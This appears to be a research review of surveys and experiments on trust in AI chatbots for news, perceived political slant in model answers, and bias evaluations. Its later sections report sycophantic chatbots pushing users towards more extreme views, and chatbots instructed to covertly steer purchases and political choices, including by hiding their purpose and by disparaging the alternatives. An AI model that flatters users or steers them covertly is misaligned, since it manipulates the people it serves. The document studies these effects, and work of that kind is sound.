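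The surveys also asked different questions, which explains some of the remaining difference. Even among people who use AI for news, 72% expressed trust in the nine-country survey and 44% in the Digital News Report. This may be because people in the nine-country survey were judging answers they had received, whereas the Digital News Report asked about news from chatbots in general. Someone may be satisfied with a few answers about the budget and still not trust chatbots as a news source. The choice of countries seems a less likely explanation, since the nine include Britain, where people are very sceptical. Simon adds that many people have no clear view of whether AI output is trustworthy. If they choose a survey's middle option, they aren't counted as trusting AI, so a finding that 20% trust it doesn't mean that 80% distrust it.

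People report less trust in AI summaries when asked to compare them with traditional search results. In a February 2025 YouGov poll, about one in five Americans called AI summaries more trustworthy than traditional results, and 33% called them less trustworthy. Yet in August of that year, Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them. The two findings are compatible, because a person can have some trust in a summary and still trust the links below it more.

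Similarly, the 21% who said they used AI for its reliability had to think it more reliable than other sources. Someone who considers ChatGPT about as dependable as an encyclopaedia, but quicker, would not choose that reason. Simon concludes that trust does not seem central to why people rely on AI. Based on the link between trust and use, the Digital News Report chapter concludes nearly the opposite, that trust plays an important role in whether people use chatbots for news at all.

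Both could be right if people need to trust a chatbot only up to a certain threshold, and above it choose the chatbot for convenience. Similarly, few diners would say they chose a restaurant because its food was safe, but they would stop going if it made them ill. Discovering a slant in a chatbot's answers would then matter little to most users unless it pushed their trust below the threshold. Neither survey tested this, and people who use chatbots for news without saying they trust them may have a low threshold.

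### Summaries that people did not ask for

Self-selection should matter less for the AI summaries in search results, because people see them without deciding to use AI. Pew asked American adults about these summaries from 24 to 30 August 2026. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% said they saw them at least sometimes. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% in 2025. The summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

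The news digest Plainspoke (2026) reports that 58% of people who had seen the summaries said they trusted the information at least somewhat, and it gives the sample size as 5,166. A quarter found the summaries extremely or very useful, 51% somewhat useful, and 24% not too useful or not useful at all. Trust among people who merely come across AI answers falls between trust among people who had asked AI factual questions (75%) and trust among everyone (20%). "At least some" trust includes weak trust. In 2025, 53% had at least some trust in the summaries, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

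The share of all American adults who trust AI summaries rose by about nine points between 2025 and 2026, compared with five points among those who had seen one. In 2025, 74% of adults had seen a summary, even if only rarely, and 53% of them trusted the summaries, which is about 39% of all adults. In 2026, 83% had seen one and 58% of them trusted the summaries, or about 48% of all adults. Roughly half of the nine-point increase came from more people having seen the summaries, and the rest from greater trust among those who had.

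Pew also found that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Among people who ever get news this way, 57% said they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. Nobody checked whether the information was inaccurate, so an unknown share of these reports are false alarms, and errors that people didn't notice are not counted.

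Users don't sound confident in their judgement. Plainspoke reports that 29% of users find it easy to tell what is true when they get news from chatbots, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure. Detecting slant is probably harder still, since a slanted answer may contain no false statements to check.

People who notice mistakes often keep using chatbots for news, as one would expect if they value speed and ease. However, only current users were asked about errors. Anyone who had quit because of mistakes would have said they "never" use chatbots for news and been left out, so the survey can't show how many people quit for that reason.

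### What people say raises or lowers their trust

Some users check an answer by clicking on its sources. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets who click through to news stories why they do it. Among chatbot users, 51% wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than either group to click to verify the news or find out about the source. They may be more suspicious, and they may also need less extra detail because the chatbot has already given them a full answer.

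Trust depends partly on which company made the system. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, people trusted a few big brands most, and ChatGPT ranked first. It was also the most widely used system, so familiarity may explain its lead better than quality does. In the European broadcasters' audit, ChatGPT presented opinion as fact slightly more often than its rivals and made the most factual errors.

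Knowledge of AI seems to lower trust a little. The 2026 nine-country survey measured this knowledge with 52 true-or-false statements. fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the survey, reports that people who knew more trusted AI slightly less and used it slightly less, after controlling for how many AI systems and features they were aware of. Knowing about AI's limitations accounted for the difference. This doesn't show that knowledgeable people are better at telling good answers from bad. They might just be more doubtful of every answer, which would shift their criterion without changing d′.

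Distrust of other sources may send people towards chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. These users want a judgement, so a chatbot that gives one isn't adding an opinion they didn't ask for. But they asked because they didn't know whom to believe, so they are badly placed to notice if the judgement is slanted.

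### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Readers may judge an AI answer by the news organisations it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) presents an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Trust in the AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

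Reeves was writing on behalf of the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which commissioned the research and wants AI companies to recognise what publishers' work is worth to them. The numbers are still useful, but Reeves's interpretation should be treated with caution. Reeves argues that a reader's opinion of the cited brand determines whether the reader trusts the answer. But some people are more trusting in general, and their trust in both the BBC and chatbots would produce the same correlation even if the citation had no effect. Experiments that show people the same answer with different citations can test this better.

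Most readers have no opinion of a specialist journal or a local paper in another country. If Reeves is right, the low figure for neutral sources means these readers would trust an accurate answer based on one of them much less than a slanted answer that named a famous broadcaster. A reader who trusts *Tagesschau*, for example, might accept the opinions on climate change that Gemini attributed to it in the European audit.

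The cited organisation may also take the blame for mistakes. In its October 2025 audience research, the BBC found that just over a third of British adults surveyed trusted AI to summarise news accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. When people saw errors in the summaries, they blamed news providers as well as AI developers, even for errors the AI had introduced. The BBC shares the AOP members' interest here, since it wants AI companies to take responsibility for what they do with its journalism.

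Misplaced blame would weaken the feedback that, according to Lee and See, keeps trust in line with performance. A user who finds a false quotation in an AI answer and concludes that the newspaper is careless may go on trusting the chatbot as before and read the newspaper less, which also makes the next error less likely to come to light.

### Perceived bias and trust

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey of people who use AI for emotional support, links trust directly to perceived bias, unlike the figures so far. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues questioned 1,343 active users in the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. They wanted a proper scale for perceived bias because earlier research had lacked one. They cite a review of 15 bias studies, which found that only two had defined their terms explicitly and none had used a validated questionnaire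 to measure how users experience bias.

The study's scale of perceived bias includes complaints that the system makes prejudiced assumptions about the user's culture, religion, gender or sexual orientation, pushes a single viewpoint on well-being, and fails to admit its limitations. In a structural equation model, which estimates a network of assumed relations between questionnaire scores at once, users who perceived more bias trusted the system less. Those who found it more private, more tailored to them and more humanlike trusted it more.

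The result is in the expected direction, but it is only a correlation. The survey collected all the answers at one time, so the model can't show that perceived bias lowered trust. People who already distrusted a chatbot may have been more willing to agree that it was prejudiced. The sample also excludes anyone who had stopped using AI for emotional support because it seemed biased. Being stereotyped while discussing one's marriage is a personal slight, which may damage trust in a way that a slanted summary of a tax reform does not. Only the complaint about a single viewpoint comes close to editorialising as defined here.

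The study also suggests that the link between trust and use varies between groups. Among more educated and better-off users, those who trusted the system more used it more. Among older and poorer users, use was linked to practical benefits, such as having someone to talk to at any hour, but not to trust. If the same holds when people use AI for information, a loss of trust would change the first group's habits, while the second would keep relying on answers it doesn't particularly believe. Average trust figures would then be a poor guide to who is exposed to slanted answers.

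### What people cannot report about themselves

According to fg-zettelkasten, YouGov's nine-country survey used quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning instead of random sampling, and the researchers treated differences of up to two points as meaningless. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and the quotas don't correct for that. Pew's panel consists of randomly selected adults (Reed, 2026, *Methodology*), which reduces this problem, but it covers only one country.

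Better sampling does not correct for inaccurate answers. Nine per cent of Pew's respondents weren't sure how often they saw AI summaries, and others who gave a definite answer may have been guessing. People also like to say they check their sources. In the Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Since only 9% in those markets used chatbots for news, this implies nearly half of those users regularly click. The Reuters Institute warns that poor memory and a wish to look respectable may distort such figures, and records of actual clicks are a better guide.

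People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. Someone who picks "faster" from a list may have started using ChatGPT because a colleague did, and kept using it because it agreed with him. Few people would say they use a system because it flatters them, so sycophancy would rarely appear among the reasons they give.

The most serious limit of surveys for studying editorialising is that people cannot report a slant they did not notice. A reader persuaded by a slanted answer will probably call it fair and say she trusts it, just as a reader of a good answer would. The 75% of users who trust AI's factual answers could include any number of people persuaded in this way. The users' trust may be well founded, but testing this requires showing people answers whose slant researchers have already measured.

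## Rating studies of which answers people call biased

To detect editorialising, readers have to recognise opinions that look like reports. Many Americans find this hard even with single sentences. In 2018 Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults to classify ten news-style statements as factual or opinion. A statement counted as factual if it could be proved or disproved, even if it was false. Only 26% correctly identified all five factual statements, and 35% correctly identified all five opinions. People were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their party. For example, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans classed as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States.

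In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) ran a similar test with twelve statements, and nearly half of their respondents did no better than chance. Partisans' mistakes also tended to favour their own side, which guessing alone would not produce.

Unlike those two tests, studies of chatbots' political answers usually have no answer key, because nobody can look up the neutral reply to a question such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Researchers instead show people answers and ask how slanted they seem. These ratings measure perceived slant, and people disagree about how much the ratings also show about the answers themselves.

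### Which party an answer seems to favour

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. They had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 judgements, about 18 each, of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. They were asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then about the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

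Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the answers. When the researchers grouped the models by developer, Republicans saw a left-wing slant at all eight companies and Democrats at seven. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI came second, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

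A model can have an average score near zero because answers slanted in opposite directions cancel out. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. Participants thought it favoured the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither party on 21. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and participants saw a slant towards the Democrats on 27 topics and none on the other three.

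The most informative part of the result is that both parties saw a slant to the left. Democrats reported it even though readers should be most likely to miss a slant towards their own side. The hostile media effect can't be the whole explanation, because it would have led Democrats to see a slant to the right. It may still explain why Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did. Hiding the models' names prevented people from judging an answer by ChatGPT's reputation, but the reputation of AI in general could still influence them.

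Participants rated one answer, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. It argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. Westwood and colleagues then told models to be neutral. A Google model's neutral answer to the same question gave strong arguments for both sides and ended by noting that the states remain divided. Participants found the neutral answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

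The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". The study doesn't separate the effect of these words from that of the added arguments. If the words account for much of the combined effect, a company could make a one-sided answer seem fair by adding a few such words.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. This time participants saw Musk's Grok as the most left-wing model, and they placed every major model except Gemini noticeably on the left. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, so the parties still partly agreed, though less than in the first round. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers rated unslanted than to those rated as favouring either party. Hall concludes that people don't want chatbots to echo their politics.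 But people may also call an answer unslanted because they like it, and the ratings can't show which judgement came first.

### Answers that both sides approve of

A chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion can seem free of slant because it favours neither party, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to understand the debate. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a standard that also requires people to approve of the answer.

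Suppose that two groups disagree about an issue. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the first group's approval of the answer and s₂(x, y) the second group's. Discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one group more and the other no less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

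y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

("Arg min" means the answer that makes the expression smallest.) Stray and colleagues call this *maximum equal approval*. Without the frontier, an answer that insulted everybody equally could count as neutral. If the frontier has no gaps and includes some answers that the first group approves of more and some that the second does, it crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can only choose the best of the answers they have tested.

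Stray and colleagues picked 20 issues that divide Americans, such as gun control, school vouchers and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they found ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Five models wrote their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer that gave each side one short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. The researchers varied which side came first and limited answers to about 150 words.

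The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each person stated a position on four issues and then rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue, not by party, because most held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with "agree" at 0.75. An average of 0.68 is therefore slightly below "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

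| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it came out as most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
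| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers had equally small gaps between the sides. But both sides preferred the balanced answers by about 0.08, so on these averages Grok's answers are not on the frontier. When the researchers tested each issue separately, Grok's answer was on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, and the balanced answer was for 17.

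The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives overall, which fits the left-wing slant that Westwood and colleagues' participants saw. But on school vouchers, and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more. The two studies' results differ on Grok, perhaps because the researchers tested different versions. They also asked participants about different things, slant in one study and approval in the other. An answer can favour liberal positions in a way that conservatives notice, yet be too blunt or dull for liberals to approve of it much either.

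The results for the 20 individual issues are less reliable than the averages. Each type of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, roughly 90 from each side, so chance may have decided some of the close results. Participants were also reading someone else's question, and a person who has just typed their own angry question about deportation may have less patience with a paragraph presenting the other side's view.

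### Why balance usually wins and where it loses

Both conservatives and liberals rated balanced answers higher than the average of their ratings for the two kinds of one-sided answer. Conservatives gave 0.74 to answers that argued their side and 0.47 to answers that argued the other, an average of about 0.61, but they gave balanced answers 0.68. Liberals gave balanced answers 0.69, compared with an average of 0.62 for one-sided answers. Most people evidently mind reading the opposing case much less when the answer also presents their own.

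Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee this result. One side might have distrusted AI more, or thought the model had chosen weak arguments for its position. Counting words could not have ruled out either problem.

Balanced answers still lose some approval among people who would rather hear only their own side. The average loss was below 10% for both conservatives and liberals, but it was 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that the question didn't have two sides because the other side was simply wrong. Someone who thinks abortion is killing may regard an even summary as a moral failure, and stronger arguments for the other side would make the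 summary seem worse to them.

Even on abortion, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced format therefore fails more because it leaves users with a large incentive to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them than because it provokes outrage. On issues where this incentive is large, a company that wants to keep its users may be tempted to let its chatbot take their side.

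### The cues people mention

Stray and colleagues also asked participants to explain what they liked or disliked. People strongly disliked an answer, with an average of 0.25 or less over seven statements about it, in 8% of cases, or more than 2,400 times. The researchers used GPT-5 and their own reading to draw up a list of 22 complaints, and had a smaller model mark which ones each comment contained. These are some of the complaints, as shares of the comments from people who strongly disliked the answer:

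| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Advocacy where analysis was wanted | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| Generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Too sure about contested claims | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Selective use of evidence | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Factual errors | 6% | 4% | 4% |
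| Unreliable or biased sources | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Most of these cues are visible in the answer itself. One participant thought Claude was biased because it called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend", an explicit verdict in loaded words. Few people mentioned missing evidence or poor sources, as the Port Ellery example would suggest. But people do notice when a whole side of a familiar argument is missing, because they can remember it.

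Complaints about balanced answers give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Only 4% of readers strongly disliked a balanced answer, and 45% of those called it one-sided although it gave both sides equal space, so about 2% of all its readers made this complaint. Of the readers of answers that argued one side, 14% strongly disliked the answer and 60% of those called it one-sided, which is about 8% of all its readers. If each complaint counts as a flag, d′ is about 0.7, which is better than guessing but not good. These figures leave out readers who noticed a slant and didn't mind it, or minded it only mildly, so the true noticing rate must be higher than 8%.

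An answer that opens with a verdict may strike one reader as honest and another as editorialising, so a company can't satisfy both with a rule against verdicts. Readers who liked balanced answers praised their neutral tone (88%) and even presentation (66%), but mentioned clarity less often than readers who liked the other kinds. About a fifth of those who liked a default answer liked that it took a reasoned position, and one praised Grok for stating its view at once without sugar-coating it.

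Participants were also less willing to agree that they could trust the AI than that the answer was fair. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, found a similar difference when it asked participants to compare pairs of models. Those participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. They may have found both models trustworthy, or they may have been unable to tell. If they couldn't tell, a high rating for an answer is weak evidence that people trust the system that wrote it.

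### Agreement that passes for neutrality

Stray and colleagues found that people rated answers that argued only their own side as almost exactly as fair as balanced ones. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" differed by no more than 2% on average between the two. Most people called the one-sided answers fair, even though these left out the entire opposing case. The researchers also asked about bias, but only bias *against* the reader's view, so that question could not have detected the one-sidedness either.

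*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which about 3,300 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Yet it was the agreeable chatbots that made their views more extreme and more certain, apparently through a one-sided choice of facts.

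In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied a non-political topic, advice about personal conflicts. People who received flattering advice became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice as better and trusted the chatbot more.

These findings make Hall's conclusion about echo chambers less reassuring. People gave higher marks to answers they called unslanted, but some of those answers may have seemed unslanted because they agreed with the reader. When Stray and colleagues controlled the slant, each side most approved of answers that argued its own case. People could sincerely prefer neutral answers and still choose a slanted one every time, if answers they agree with seem neutral to them.

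A chatbot that adapts to its users' politics would be the hardest kind to catch, because liberals and conservatives would each get answers that matched their views and report that it was fair. A rating study that shows everyone the same answers cannot detect this slant, which appears only when users compare the different answers they received.

### Changing the words or changing the frame

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether perceived slant depends on a text's wording as well as the reader's politics. From twenty opinion headlines published by MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, they chose the ten that a group of conservatives had trusted least. They then showed 179 Republicans each headline, at random either as published or after a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. Readers rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told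 the whole story, and how willing they were to consider its point of view.

The milder words did not change any of the three ratings. In a second experiment, the model changed the headlines' framing of the issue as well as their wording. Conservatives found these headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not rate the new versions lower, though they might have if they had wanted their own side's language.

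In the Port Ellery example, changing "plunged" to "fell" would be the first kind of edit. The answer would still open with a verdict and leave out the auditor, so a sceptical resident might distrust it as much as before. The result suggests that hedging words alone don't explain why people preferred the neutral answers in Westwood and colleagues' study. But these headlines were much shorter than AI answers and came from opinion articles, where readers expect a point of view.

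Feroz and Kunst repeated the experiments on six language models, instructing them to answer as people with the participants' characteristics. All six wrongly predicted that milder words would work, and three wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. The models could edit a headline to sound less partisan, but they were poor at predicting whether partisans would notice.

### Accurate facts that look slanted

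A party's supporters may rate an accurate answer as biased because it contains a fact that embarrasses the party. A company that trained its models on such ratings would teach them to leave the fact out. The Pew test shows that this risk is real. More than a third of Republicans did not class a true statement about Obama's birthplace as factual, even though they weren't asked whether they believed it.

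Westwood and colleagues reply that their questions mostly concern values that facts can't settle, and that Democrats and independents, like Republicans, saw slant. The argument about values is good for the death penalty but weaker for tariffs, another of their topics, where people disagree about who ends up paying as well as about what matters. In Harrison's article, Hall concedes that accurate answers don't always seem neutral and that neutral ones can be inaccurate. The researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and Hall thought people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

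Hall also gives an example of neutrality going wrong. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google soon fixed the problem. Hall argues that a model should set out both sides when a question depends on values but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, and admits that deciding which questions are settled is "enormously difficult".

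Stray and colleagues avoided purely factual questions. They asked about taxing carbon emissions, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that maximum equal approval should push answers towards accuracy, because opponents will object to misleading claims and lower the score.

There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The formula contains no term for truth. Opponents can object only to errors they recognise, and participants seldom complained of factual errors. An answer that told each side one comforting falsehood could please both and reach the frontier. Researchers could test the hypothesis by inserting known errors into balanced answers and checking whether approval falls, and whether it falls as much when the errors flatter the reader.

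The method also needs a rule for which positions deserve a paragraph. Stray and colleagues suggest giving space according to how many people hold a view. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population would have its position included. This prevents a company from dismissing a popular view as fringe, but it selects views by how many people hold them, regardless of the evidence. The researchers argue that excluding a large faction is itself dangerous, though they allow exceptions for views such as those that incite violence.

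Counting arguments is a way to check the ratings without relying on partisans' feelings. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and recorded which sides' arguments the answers included. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-wing arguments and one contained only right-wing arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Westwood and colleagues' first participants had also perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes that the *Post* based its questions on that research, so the two tests are not fully independent. However, dislike of accurate facts can't explain why an answer gives only one side's arguments.

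The 80% figure depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that got a similar result with the *Post*'s instructions. Removing the 30-word limit on answers lowered the share of left-only answers to 62%, and removing all of the *Post*'s standing instructions, such as the one to write at a ninth-grade level, lowered it to 34%. A model limited to 30 words will often have to choose a side. In ordinary use the share is probably below 80%, but a third of answers with only left-wing arguments is still a lot, and users who ask for short answers may get more of them.

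### Bias tests that AI models grade

AI companies have built tests that don't need public ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which models received 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as persuasive essays for and against a health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

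A model can do well on this test and still give slanted answers to neutral questions. A skilled advocate could write equally good essays for both parties but argue for abolition when asked about the death penalty. That may explain why Grok scored 96% on this test while Hall's participants thought it was the most left-wing major model of the same period. Gemini did well on both measures.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to ordinary questions. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

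- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is free of bias, o3 scored 0.138, the worst of the older models. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, with strongly charged liberal questions having the largest effect. Stray and colleagues likewise found that people approved less of answers to charged questions, so models did worst on these questions in both the automated test and the public rating.

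OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in everyday use show any sign of political bias. Westwood and colleagues looked only at politics and found that o3 seemed slanted on 27 of 30 contested topics. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI's figure is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. OpenAI's test left out answers that use web search, so it would miss any slant in the choice of sources.

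Both companies used their own models as graders, and Hall objects that this is like students marking their own exams. Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade some of the same replies, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Westwood and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would call biased, much as Feroz and Kunst's simulated readers were.

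An automated grader can still be useful if it applies a stated rule that a person could check, such as whether both essays cite evidence. Public ratings show whether people will accept the result. Neither test establishes that the evidence is correct, so someone who knows the subject, like the journalists in the European audit, has to check it.

### The American neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and truthful. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* quotes the order's call for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the models it uses for both its government and public products.

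Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests that autumn, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Hall notes that the administration had not said how to define or measure ideological bias. The choice of test matters, because in 2025 Grok would have passed Anthropic's test comfortably but done badly if the government had asked the public to judge bias.

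## Experiments in which an AI is set up to steer its users

Rating studies show which answers people call slanted, but not whether slanted answers change what people think or do. To test that, researchers instruct a chatbot or writing assistant to favour a product or an opinion, then randomly assign people to use it, usually without telling them about the slant. Because the researchers know which product or opinion the answers favour, they can measure whether people notice the steering and whether noticing protects them from it. Between 15% and 61% of people noticed covert steering, depending on the experiment, and noticing seems to have given them little protection.

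### Steering what people buy and think

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro built a realistic online bookshop for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books on display were "sponsored", so they were no better on average than the others, and someone choosing freely would take one about 20% of the time. One of the five groups used an ordinary search page, and the other four used a chatbot running one of five leading models.

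The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The last column shows how the share of people keeping their book changed once they learned about the steering.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
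| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, told to hide its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Listing sponsored books first, whether on a search page or in a chat, had little effect on the share of people who chose one. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised that share by 34 percentage points. Which AI model the chatbot used made little difference.

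Labels did not significantly reduce the effect. People in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw the word "Sponsored" on each promoted book, yet more than half still chose one. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect differences of about ten points, so labels may have a small effect that it missed. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single trial.

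After choosing, people could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people who had given in to pressure would have taken the money more readily. This may go too far, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have been strongly attached to their choice.

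Chatbots can also steer political decisions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

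In the other task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of a bigger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high with the conservative version as with the neutral one, for both parties. The liberal version raised support no more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one also moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. Researchers who use a "neutral" chatbot as their baseline can therefore underestimate how much a slanted one influences people, because the baseline may have a slant of its own.

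### Selling one option by neglecting the others

The bookshop chatbots seldom made things up. Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques in the transcripts and found outright inventions only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for sponsored books. But nearly every sales conversation contained such praise, so it could not explain why only some ended with the user choosing a sponsored book.

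The two best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats and warnings about the other books, which the chatbots added 55 points more often than for sponsored ones, and flat, brief descriptions of those books (42 points more often). Tailoring the pitch to the customer was the third. These are only correlations, because the models chose their techniques during each conversation and may have used different ones with customers who were easier to persuade.

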